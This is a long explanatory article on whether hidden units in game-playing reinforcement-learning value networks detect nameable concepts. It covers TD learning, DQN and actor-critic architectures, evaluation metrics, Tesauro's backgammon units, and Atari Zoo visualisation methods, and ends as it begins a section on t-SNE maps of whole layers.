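# Concept neurons in deep value networks: do hidden units in game-playing agents respond to meaningful things?

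## What a value network computes and what counts as a concept neuron

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Many such agents contain a value network, a neural network that estimates future reward from what the agent observes at one moment. The network has layers of hidden units, also called neurons, between its input and output, and each unit computes a single number. Researchers have reported units whose number goes up when something with an ordinary name is present, such as a submarine on an Atari screen or both legs of a landing craft touching the ground. A unit of this sort is a concept neuron. Finding one does not show that the network uses it, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

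### Observation, reward and value

An observation is what the agent receives at one moment. In backgammon, it is a board position. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, it is a short list of numbers such as height and speed. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the two-legs-down unit in an agent with that kind of input. In Atari games, the observation is a stack of images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) turned each screen into an 84-by-84 greyscale image and fed the network the last four, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

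The reward is one number per time step. In the Atari work it was the change in the game score, clipped during training so that every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. This matters in a search for concepts because enemies worth different numbers of points then give the same reward.

Adding up the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less, gives the discounted return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

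The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average from state s if it keeps playing as it does now. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then plays as it does now. Strictly, s is the full state and the network receives only an observation of it, but most authors write s for both.

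Value depends on how the agent currently plays. An approaching enemy raises the expected reward for an agent that reliably shoots it and lowers it for one that doesn't. A unit for "enemy" could therefore raise the estimate in one trained network and lower it in another.

Nobody gives the network the true value of an observation to copy. The usual substitute is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the reward just received and the estimate one step later:

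V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the current estimate is 5.0, the agent takes a step and gets a reward of 1, and the estimate for the new observation is 6.0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. The target is 1.4 higher than the old estimate, and this difference is the temporal-difference error. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the old estimate rises to 5.0 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 5.14.

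Repeating this many times spreads the value of a reward back to the moments that led up to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a column of three squares, where the only reward is a 1 for stepping down off the bottom square. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the value of "down" becomes 1 for the bottom square in the first episode, 0.9 for the middle square in the second, and 0.81 for the top square in the third.

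A table of values is practical for three squares but not for screens full of pixels, so a network estimates the values instead. Training uses the error to adjust each of the network's weights in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the estimate. Training therefore shapes a hidden unit only through its effect on the output.

### Q-networks and actor-critic networks

Two designs account for most of the networks in this literature. One is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which the 2013 Atari network uses. That network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, then a layer of 256 hidden units, then one output for each legal action, which gives the estimated Q of that action. Apart from some random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest output. Among later versions, Double DQN uses one copy of the network to pick the next action and another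 to rate it. Dueling DQN computes V and the relative merit of each action separately and then adds them. Rainbow, as Murphy recounts, combined six such improvements. In all of these versions, the agent uses the value estimates to choose its actions, but a hidden unit that raises every Q by the same amount changes the estimates without changing which action the agent chooses.

An actor-critic network has a policy output (the actor), which gives a probability for each action, and a value output (the critic). Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one convolutional network for both, "with all non-output layers shared". The shared layers are called the trunk. During training, an action becomes more likely if the return that follows it is higher than the critic's value estimate. After training, the agent would play exactly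 the same without the value output.

The term "value unit" is ambiguous when the policy and value outputs share a trunk. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that such a network must be trained on a single loss that combines a policy term with the error in the value estimate, so both terms affect the same hidden units. Training may have produced a unit that responds to enemies because enemies predict lost lives, or because the agent has to dodge them, and the unit's activity alone doesn't show which. Removing the unit may also worsen the agent's play, even though the value output doesn't choose moves, because the policy output uses the same unit.

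There is evidence that choosing actions and estimating value call for different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared the features learned by separate actor and critic networks with those learned by a shared trunk. In Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, the separate critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. Information about the action the agent had just taken rose 23% in the actor and fell 48% in the critic. This difference did not extend to information about the value itself, which rose in both networks, by 37% and 41%.

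Sharing persists because it lets each objective benefit from features learned for the other, though *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) notes that separate networks keep the two objectives from interfering with each other. A concept neuron in a shared trunk is therefore not by itself evidence of what value learning produces. A unit can still be much more closely tied to one objective than the other. In a Pong agent described in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one unit tracks the value estimate fairly well but barely distinguishes between the moves.

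### Why concepts might or might not appear

The search for concept neurons started with image classifiers. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a scene classifier with units that fire on planes, heads and fur. Removing its "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

That unit formed without anyone labelling snow, but people had labelled every training picture with the name of a scene, and snow is a good clue to "ski resort". A value network gets much less information, and none of it names an object. Its only learning signal is the reward, as *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) points out. In Atari games the reward is often zero, and feedback on an action may come thousands of steps late.

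Enemies, coins and cliffs have different consequences, so distinguishing them may help a network predict those consequences. But the network outputs only one number, so it could represent any two situations with the same prospects identically. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this for the actor with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and either accepts or rejects them. The most compact representation that still allows perfect performance has two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and contains no other information about the shape of the parts. By the same reasoning, a critic's most compact representation would distinguish only observations that differ in value.

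But the argument concerns the final code. A network that starts from pixels must still determine what the part looks like before it can reject it. An intermediate layer might do that in terms a person would recognise, or it might equally use a mixture of edges and textures that has no name. Researchers can't tell which from theory alone, so they have examined intermediate layers directly.

### Units, channels and directions

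Researchers have examined different parts of these networks, the simplest being a unit in a fully connected layer. The unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and, in most of these networks, replaces a negative total with zero. Feucht and Bau give a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which makes the unit's activity about 0.67.

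In a convolutional layer, the same weights apply at every position of the image. The first layer of the 2013 Atari network applies 16 filters at each position in a 20-by-20 grid, so it computes 6,400 numbers. Some authors call each filter a neuron, while others use the word for each of the 6,400 numbers. Here a unit is one of those numbers, and a channel is a filter together with its outputs at all positions. A single first-layer unit in that network receives only an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, so it cannot respond to an enemy elsewhere, but its channel covers the whole screen.

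A direction is a weighted combination of units in one layer, for instance 0.8 times one unit minus 0.6 times another. A single unit is the special case where all the other weights are zero. In a convolutional layer, a direction can combine whole channels, with the same weights at every position of the image. The coin and buzzsaw detectors in *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of the platform game CoinRun, are directions of this type. The standard way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from all the units of a layer at once. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies probes to an agent for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and defines a concept as a rule that sorts game states into classes, such as the number of target squares still empty. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information,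 but not that any single unit is a concept neuron, because the information may be spread over hundreds of units.

### Four claims and how to measure them

To call a unit an "enemy neuron" can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. Response: the unit is more active when an enemy is present than when there is none.
2. Selectivity: it responds to little else.
3. Influence: changing the unit's activity changes the value estimate or the action.
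4. Generality: all this holds outside the setting where somebody found the unit, for example in new levels or in a network trained afresh.

Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker ones. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, since a unit that responds to a dozen unrelated things can still have a large influence.

For response and selectivity, counting goes a long way. Take 10,000 frames from an agent's games and record whether an enemy is on the screen and whether the unit is active:

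| | Enemy | No enemy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Unit silent | 140 | 9,460 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of active frames that contain an enemy, 360/400 = 0.90. Recall is the share of enemy frames in which the unit is active, 360/500 = 0.72. Jaccard similarity divides the number of frames with both an active unit and an enemy by the number with at least one of them, which gives 360/(360 + 40 + 140) = 0.67. A unit active in 400 random frames would coincide with an enemy in about 20 of them, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.02, so this unit plainly responds to enemies. This result still calls for some caution, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the 500 enemy frames may come from only ten encounters.

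Plain accuracy would be a poor choice here. The unit's activity matches the enemy's presence or absence in 98.2% of frames, but a unit that never activates would still score 95%, because the enemy is absent from 95% of frames.

Precision alone can also mislead, and it is in effect what people measure when they look for what the inputs that most excite a unit have in common. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a unit that fires for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "animal" and "pet" both have a precision of 1, since every picture that excites the unit shows an animal that is also a pet. Jaccard similarity is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal". (They swap the terms "precision" and "recall" as used here, because they treat the concept as predicting the unit.) They then tested 18 measures by deleting correct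 labels or adding surplus ones and checking whether the scores fell as they should. Five measures passed, including Jaccard similarity, but precision and recall each failed when used alone.

Jaccard similarity depends on the cut-off researchers choose for counting a unit as "active", because a unit's activity is a continuous number. If 500 of 10,000 frames contain an enemy and a unit counts as active only in its top 1% of frames, it is active in 100 frames, and even a perfect enemy detector cannot score above 0.20. Scores from studies with different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

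Counting how often a unit's activity coincides with a concept doesn't show whether the unit influences the output. If a unit in the last hidden layer of a value network has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of −0.3 to the value output, it contributes −0.6, and setting it to zero (an ablation) raises the estimate by 0.6. If the weight were zero, the unit would contribute nothing, even with a perfect Jaccard similarity. A unit's effect on the output can also differ from what its inputs suggest. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for features of a language model, which are directions that an auxiliary network had extracted from the model's activity. Among features with a reliable interpretation at both ends, 70.7% had an input meaning and an output meaning that were not equivalent. That figure should not be applied to Atari agents, which are very different from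 language models, but it is a good reason to test influence separately.

Testing whether a unit responds to enemies in general requires new data. If every enemy in the 10,000 frames happened to enter from the right, a unit that responds to any movement at the right-hand edge could produce the same table as one that responds to enemies. We could distinguish the two only with frames in which enemies come from somewhere else or something harmless comes from the right.

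## Reading a unit from its input weights: backgammon

The earliest clear case of a value network with interpretable hidden units comes from backgammon. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a network to estimate each side's chances from the board position, then published a diagram of two hidden units' input weights. One unit seemed to detect a lead in the race and the other a promising attack. He based both interpretations on the weights alone, without recording what either unit did during a game.

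Backgammon is a race between two players, Black and White, who roll dice to move 15 men each in opposite directions along 24 locations. The first to take all their men off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not yet taken any off. A lone man on a location is a "blot". If an opponent lands on it, it goes to the bar and must re-enter at the far end of the board before its owner can move anything else. Two or more men on one location make a "point", where the opponent cannot land.

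### The network and its training

The network has 198 inputs. Each of the board's 24 points has four inputs per colour, which makes 192. Three of the four are for exactly one, two and three men, and the fourth gives the number beyond three. The other six inputs give the men each side has on the bar, the men each side has taken off, and whose turn it is. None of the inputs measures anything a player would have to work out, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance of being hit.

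Each of the 40 hidden units computes a weighted sum x of all 198 inputs and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a value between 0 and 1. Four output units then estimate each side's chances of a win and of a gammon.

The program learned by playing against itself. At each turn it tried every legal move and chose the one leading to the position it estimated to be best for the side to move. The only reward came at the end of the game. Tesauro used a form of temporal-difference learning that also uses each error to correct earlier estimates, with the correction multiplied by 0.7 for each step back. A network with random starting weights won about 1% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. After 200,000 games of self-play, which took two weeks of computing, the best network won 66.2%. He estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% and an expert about 75%.

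For comparison, he trained networks with the same inputs to prefer a human expert's moves in more than 15,000 positions. The best of these won 59.4% against Gammontool and lost to the self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. So the self-taught network's hidden units were useful, and whatever they represented came from the results of games rather than from a teacher.

### The race unit and the attack unit

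The diagram shows each weight as a square, white for positive and black for negative, with larger squares for larger weights. Each location on the board has its own row.

In the race unit, the weights on Black's men are negative and grow linearly in magnitude with the location number. Black's men leave the board from their home, locations 1 to 6, so a location's number is also the distance a Black man there still has to travel. The men's combined contribution is therefore negative and proportional to the total distance Black has left, which backgammon players work out by hand and call the pip count. If the weight were −0.1 per step, a man on location 20 would contribute −2.0 and a man on location 5 would contribute −0.5. The unit also has a positive weight for Black men already off the board and a negative weight for White men already off. Together, these weights make the unit more active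 when Black is close to finishing.

But a lead is a difference between two sides, and the patterns Tesauro picked out don't include one for the White men still on the board. By his description, the unit mostly measures Black's progress.

The attack unit has strong positive weights for points that Black holds in Black's home board and for White men on the bar. It also has positive weights for White blots, and negative weights for points that White holds in Black's home board. These signs make sense to a player because a White man that has been hit must re-enter through Black's home board, where Black's points block it. White blots are targets, and a White point in Black's home board gives the man a safe place to land.

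Both units have positive weights to the outputs for a Black win and a Black gammon, and negative weights to the corresponding outputs for White, so the estimate moves in Black's favour when either unit becomes more active.

This reading was possible because every input stands for a named fact and only one hidden layer lies between the inputs and the output. Even one hidden layer had been an obstacle a few years before. Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, called the analysis of weights "an exceedingly difficult problem". They displayed the weights of a network with 651 inputs and no hidden units, so each weight went straight to the score for a move. They could see from the diagram that the network gave higher scores to moves that make points and lower scores to moves that leave blots exposed. With a hidden layer, a reader has to work out what raises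 each unit and then which way that unit moves the output.

It also helped that a unit computes a weighted sum before the squashing, and both concepts are close to weighted sums. The pip count is exactly one. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that his networks learned such concepts first, for example that blots are bad and points are good, and learned context-dependent ones later. For instance, the point on location 7 is a valuable block early in the game but a liability once the player's other men are home. He guessed that simple sums over the raw board would be less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

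### How far the diagram supports the names

Tesauro worded his 1992 claims fairly carefully, writing that the hidden units had "apparently" discovered useful features, that a knowledgeable player could interpret "some" of the structure in the weights, and that the two units "appear" to be detectors. His 1995 article makes slightly stronger claims. It describes the weight patterns as "roughly corresponding" to useful features and concludes that the networks appeared capable of automatic feature discovery, a goal of game-learning research since Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. But it cites the 1992 diagram as evidence and adds no new units.

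The diagram shows two of the 40 units in one network. With no description of the other 38, it's unclear whether these two are typical or the most readable. The names also depend on what an experienced player recognises in a pattern of squares, with no second reader and no rule for when a pattern counts as a match.

Selectivity is the weakest part of the case, because nobody recorded the units' activity. Late in a game, all of Black's men may be in Black's home board with every White man already past them, which leaves nothing to attack. The "attack" unit might still be quite active in such a plain race, because Black's points in the home board carry strong positive weights. Whether it is depends on the exact sizes of the weights, and could be checked by counting over real positions, as with the enemy detector earlier.

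Because of the squashing function, a weight's effect also depends on the rest of the unit's total. Suppose a White man on the bar adds 2 to the total. If the total was −1, the unit's activity rises from 0.27 to 0.73. If it was already 3, the activity rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. A diagram of weights doesn't show the unit's usual total, so it doesn't show whether a weight matters a lot or hardly at all.

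The evidence on influence is somewhat better. In a network this shallow, the sign of a unit's output weight determines whether the unit raises or lowers the estimate. But Tesauro did not report the size of the effect, or remove either unit to see whether play got worse. Other units might duplicate or cancel their effects. His later figures show that hidden units matter as a group. In Tesauro (1998), *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, the 1992 networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units win 56.4%, 61.9% and 65.5% of their games against Gammontool. These networks were trained separately, so comparing them does not show how much any particular unit contributes.

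Although it had a race unit, the network was poor at racing. It chose the expert's move in about 65% of 248 racing positions, substantially less often than networks trained only on races. The 66.2% against Gammontool does not reflect this weakness, because Gammontool's own algorithm took over both sides once the game became a race. Tracking the race even roughly is still useful, since the race affects each side's chances from the opening onwards, but choosing between two racing moves is harder because it often depends on differences of 1% or less.

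The hidden units also had not learned every useful feature. When Tesauro gave a network the hand-made features of his earlier program Neurogammon as extra inputs, it was winning 71% of its games against Gammontool and still improving. Networks of this kind became TD-Gammon, which by 1995 played nearly as well as the world's best players.

### Whether temporal-difference learning was needed

Much of the 1992 network's success may be due to backgammon itself. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network with 20 hidden units by hill-climbing. They started with all weights at zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and played the two against each other. If the challenger won, they moved the weights 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against the program Pubeval, and their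 best players reached about 45%. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had given some advantage but "was not essential" to the 1992 network's success.

In his reply, Tesauro tested his 20-unit network against Pubeval, and it won 55.7% of games, a large gap by backgammon standards. He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment, reached 41%, and found that the weights were still very small when progress stopped. With small weights the squashing function is almost a straight line, so the network computes little more than one weighted sum of its inputs. If that explanation is right, a network can play passable backgammon while its hidden units add almost nothing. Decent play would then be poor evidence that a network has learned features, so evidence for the race and attack units has to come from the units themselves.

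### Othello and Go

The closest successor is a network for Othello, a game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Leouski and Utgoff (1996), in *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, trained it by self-play with temporal-difference learning, using separate sub-networks for the opening, middle and end of the game. They calculated how much a disc on each square changes the output of the most important channels. Some channels were easy to interpret. Two opening channels favoured staying within the central 16 squares, and two middle-game channels favoured the edges but not the squares next to the corners.

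The network also played as if it valued mobility (the number of moves available to a player) and edge discs that the opponent cannot flip. Leouski and Utgoff could not find either concept in the weights. They suggested that the apparent grasp of mobility might be a side effect of preferring discs near the centre. They read preferences for particular squares from the single channels, and these are again weighted sums. A list of good and bad squares cannot express mobility, which depends on how discs of both colours line up.

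They also calculated how pairs of squares interact in a whole sub-network. In the endgame sub-network, holding a corner and the square beside it was worth less than their separate values would suggest. The network also rated a position where Black could still move to a certain edge square well above one where that square was already taken. They saw this as some evidence for a notion of immediate mobility, but it comes from the network's output and doesn't point to any particular hidden unit.

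Work on Go has produced nothing comparable to the race and attack units. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, first tried a network much like the backgammon one, with 82 inputs and 40 hidden units, on a 9-by-9 board. It needed 659,000 games to slightly outperform a weak public program, and they reported no features from it. A convolutional network with fewer than 500 weights did much better, beating a commercial program at a low playing level after 3,000 games. One of its filters has a negative centre and a positive surround, which they explain by noting that a stone uses up a point of territory but helps to secure the area around it. But that filter runs directly from the board to the output layer, so it isn't a hidden unit. They describe the hidden layers' filters more loosely. Many were roughly symmetric, and the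 wide ones leading from the hidden layers to the output had large fringes, apparently to allow for the edge of the board. They don't name anything that a hidden unit detects, and their longer account, *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), doesn't interpret the network any further.

### Why the method fails on pixels

In backgammon, the input for two Black men on location 5 always has that meaning. Deep networks for board games also have inputs with fixed meanings, and researchers have correlated single units in the chess program AlphaZero with its board inputs. A network that plays from the screen has no such inputs. The 2013 Atari network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel in one of four frames. The same pixel can show a submarine now and open water a moment later, so a large weight on it doesn't identify a particular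 object.

Units beyond the first layer are harder to read because their weights attach to the outputs of other units, which have no names either. Multiplying the weights along every path from a pixel to a deep unit and adding up the products doesn't give a fixed weight for that pixel. Units in these networks replace negative totals with zero, so which units are active depends on the rest of the image. Suppose a pixel reaches a deep unit through two intermediate units, and the products along the two paths are +0.6 and −0.6. If both intermediate units are active, the pixel has no net effect. If only one is active, the effect is +0.6 or −0.6, depending on which.

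Weights can be hard to read in much smaller networks too. Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, used an early form of temporal-difference learning to train a network with ten hidden units to evaluate positions in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. Although its inputs had plain meanings, such as "this disk is on peg 2", he found it difficult to work out the units' roles from individual weights, so he plotted each unit's output for all 27 positions. One unit responded mainly to three positions just before the bottleneck that leads to moving the largest disk to the goal peg. He also suggested removing each unit in turn and watching how the evaluations changed. Neither technique requires inputs with plain meanings. Atari games have too many possible screens to plot a unit's output for each one, but it is easy to record the unit while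 the agent plays and pick out the frames that activate it most.

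## Finding the screen patches that excite a unit in Atari agents

Once researchers have found the frames that most activate a channel in a convolutional layer, they can crop them to the part of the screen that activated it. The best-known result is a channel that tracks the player's submarine in Seaquest. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from looking at images and videos, and nobody has counted how often the channel tracks the submarine correctly.

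### From a channel to a patch of screen

The method has four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, and save each observation.
2. Feed each observation to the network and record the channel's activity at every position. This grid of numbers is the activation map.
3. Find the largest number in each map, and sort the observations by it.
4. For the top observations, work out which pixels could have affected that largest number, and cut out that patch.

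The last step requires calculating how much of the screen each unit receives. Most of this work uses a 2015 version of the Atari network with three convolutional layers. Its filters are 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 3 by 3, and they move 4, 2 and 1 positions at a time (the stride). A first-layer unit receives a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A second-layer unit receives a 4 by 4 block of first-layer positions whose patches start 4 pixels apart, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels a side. A third-layer unit receives a 3 by 3 block of second-layer positions whose patches start 8 pixels apart, so it covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels a side.

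| Layer | Filter | Stride | Activation map | Patch of screen | Pixels between neighbouring patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 | 8 |

If a third-layer channel is most active in the third row and sixth column of its map, its patch starts 16 pixels from the top of the screen and 40 from the left.

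The patch covers every pixel that could have affected the unit, but the unit may depend on only a few of them. Each observation also holds four frames, so a unit may respond to a change between frames that a single picture doesn't show. Units in a fully connected layer receive information from the whole screen, so there is no patch to cut out.

### The Atari Zoo and the submarine unit

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released a collection of networks trained on 55 games with seven algorithms, along with software for inspecting them, in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X (a DQN variant that learns from hundreds of copies of the game running at once) estimate action values. A2C and IMPALA are actor-critic methods. Evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm make random changes to a network's weights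 and favour those that raise the score, without learning any value estimate. Such and colleagues trained at least three networks per game for each algorithm except DQN and Rainbow, whose networks they took from the earlier Dopamine release. For every network, they saved 2,500 time steps of play, including the activity of hidden layers.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and must surface for air before the oxygen runs out. The software can make videos that show the game beside the activity of every unit in the network. While watching an Ape-X agent, the researchers noticed a bright spot in one third-layer channel that moved with the submarine, so they ran the patch finder on that channel. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), the team's own account of the work, shows the six observations that excited the channel most. The researchers interpreted these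 as confirming that the channel tracks the submarine. If that is right, the network learned to locate the object the agent controls with only changes in the score as feedback.

The team also synthesised an image to excite the channel as much as possible, and the result was tiled with blobs that look like submarines. Uber concedes that each piece of evidence would be anecdotal alone, but argues that several together justify more confidence. That is reasonable up to a point, though the patches and the synthesised image both show only what excites the channel most. When the team fed the image back into the network, they found high activity across the channel's whole activation map, but this adds little because they had optimised the image to excite that channel.

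Such and colleagues found no comparable channel in the agents trained by evolution, where activity seemed to be spread over more units. But in all three runs of each evolutionary method, the agent took its submarine to the bottom and stayed there until the oxygen ran out, which might have made a channel that followed the submarine harder to notice in a video.

### How much the patches establish

To tell whether the channel responds to the submarine, we need to check whether the channel's peak is where the submarine is. Counting how often the channel is active when a submarine is present wouldn't help, because the submarine is on the screen nearly all the time. Six patches are weaker evidence of a match in location than they look, because third-layer patches are large and overlap heavily. A point near the middle of the screen lies inside 16 to 25 of the 49 patches, depending on its position.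 If the submarine is there, a patch picked at random will contain its centre between a third and half of the time.

If the six observations are independent, the probability of getting six hits out of six by luck is still only about 0.1% to 2%. But if they came from only two moments in the game, the probability would be between 11% and 26%. The film is better evidence on this point because it shows the channel following the submarine as it moves.

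The top patches also hide weaker responses, because six observations out of 2,500 are the top 0.24%. A channel with an activity of 10 for the submarine and 9 for every fish would produce the same six patches as one that ignores fish. A film would show the extra bright spots, but a viewer can easily miss faint or occasional ones.

Top examples have misled people about what a unit detects. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of *Understanding RL Vision*, described a case in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). All the top examples for one direction in the CoinRun network contain buzzsaws, yet the direction is often active on platforms without any. This can happen if, for example, a unit's activity is 3 for a platform alone and 4 for a platform with a buzzsaw. If 1,000 frames contain a platform and 100 of these also contain a buzzsaw, the top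 100 frames all have buzzsaws, although the unit mostly detects platforms.

A single unit can also respond to several unrelated patterns (polysemanticity). If one pattern excites the unit much more than the others, only that one appears among the top examples. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on vision models that recommends backing up top examples with controlled interventions on the feature. For the submarine channel, a researcher could erase the submarine from a frame and check that the peak disappears, or switch the channel off and see whether the Q-values change. Such and colleagues report neither test, so their evidence doesn't show whether the channel influences the agent's Q-values.

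At each step they saved the console's memory, 1,024 bits that contain the complete state of the game. They could have decoded the submarine's position from it and counted how often the channel's peak matched that position across all 2,500 observations. Instead, they used the memory to compare the playing styles of different agents.

The other gap is that the researchers don't say how many of the layer's 64 channels track something a person could name, or whether the other Ape-X runs have a channel like the submarine one. They picked that channel because it caught their attention in a film. Uber's account mentions that "some neurons" in the layer seemed to follow the submarine, so this network may have had several. Without a count, we can't tell whether nameable channels are common or rare in these agents.

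### Filters in the first layer

First-layer weights connect directly to pixels, so researchers can read them much as Tesauro read his backgammon weights. Such and colleagues found that the filters of networks trained by gradient methods often have spatial structure, and some resemble edge detectors, though less crisp than those in image classifiers, perhaps because Atari screens are visually simple. In Venture, a game that DQN and A2C often failed to learn, the filters of those networks looked closer to random. Evolved networks had less regular filters than gradient-trained ones, even where the evolved agents played competitively.

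In DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, the weights on the newest of the four frames are larger on average than those on older frames, while evolved networks weight all four about equally. The weights on older frames seem to reflect how much an agent relies on the past. Such and colleagues ranked the 55 games by how heavily DQN weighted the older frames, and compared the ranking with an earlier study that had identified eight games where DQN uses memory. Three of their top four games were among the eight, as were six of their top twelve (counting only games in both studies).

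The patch finder suggests what individual filters do. One first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent playing Seaquest was always most active at the same place on the screen, so later layers might use it as a fixed reference point. Another responded to the submarine and the oxygen meter when they were blinking, which both do when oxygen is low. Such and colleagues call it an "oxygen-detector" in one place and say that it detects blinking objects in another. The second description is safer because an 8-by-8 filter can detect blinking by comparing the same pixels in different frames. The patches can't distinguish a response to low oxygen from a response to blinking unless something blinks for another reason.

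### Synthesising an input

Patches can only come from screens the agent has visited. The alternative is to construct an image that excites the unit, using gradient ascent. The researcher starts with four frames of random noise, x, and calculates how the unit's activity a(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activity:

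x ← x + α ∂a(x)/∂x

where α sets the step size. After many repetitions the image should contain whatever the unit responds to most.

This often produces high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints. Between steps, Such and colleagues usually randomly shifted the image by a few pixels, so that a pattern had to excite the unit in slightly different positions. For some images, they also smoothed the result by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and pushed pixels towards zero if they did not help excite the unit.

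They applied the method to output units as well as hidden ones. In Seaquest, an image optimised for Rainbow's first output unit appeared to show a submarine and the seabed. Images optimised to raise or lower DQN's Q-values showed nothing recognisable. But the two networks' outputs mean different things. Rainbow estimates probabilities for a range of possible returns, and its first output unit stands for a very low return, so the image shows, in effect, what makes a bad outcome likely. A DQN output is an average over all outcomes, so many different features of the screen can raise it.

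The results for hidden units were mixed. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic, Such and colleagues synthesised images for the first three units of the fully connected layer in one DQN and one Rainbow network. One of the three Rainbow images seemed to show lanes. Taking the first three units is fairer than choosing a striking example, but three units per network are far too few to estimate how common units with recognisable images are.

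In Pong, the images for third-layer channels in both DQN and Rainbow contained vertical lines and small ball-like spots. Such and colleagues described these as "evocative appearances" that needed further work. Third-layer images for Seaquest contained what looked like game objects, although the researchers had tuned the constraints by hand to improve the images.

Combining these images with patches helped in some cases. One Rainbow channel's image contained blinking objects, and the patches showed that the channel was most active when the submarine was blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. Another channel's image was unclear, but its patches showed the submarine close to the surface of the water. That channel might still be detecting the submarine, the surface or the two together.

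Others have had less success with gradient ascent. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried it on a DQN agent with blurring, smoothing, shifting, rotation and scaling. The resulting images excited the network but looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the agent's features were too simple to reconstruct a meaningful screen. The method also failed beyond the first layer in CoinRun. Training covers only the tiny share of pixel combinations that the game can produce, so a unit may respond strongly to other combinations for reasons unrelated to the game.

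Rupprecht and colleagues solved this by training a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to generate realistic game screens from 100 numbers. They then optimised those numbers instead of the pixels. Whichever action's Q-value they maximised in Seaquest, many of the resulting screens showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to resurface. When they ran the agent, they found that it died mainly from suffocation. This finding concerns the agent's outputs, and they did not use the generator to interpret single hidden units. A generator also limits the search to screens that resemble its training data, so the results again depend partly on the agent's own play.

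### Maps of a whole layer

Earlier work examined all the units of a layer together. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the activations of the 512 units in DQN's last hidden layer across 120,000 game states. They turned each list of 512 numbers into a point on a map using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar lists close together. They coloured the points by features extracted from the game, such as the player's position or the oxygen level.

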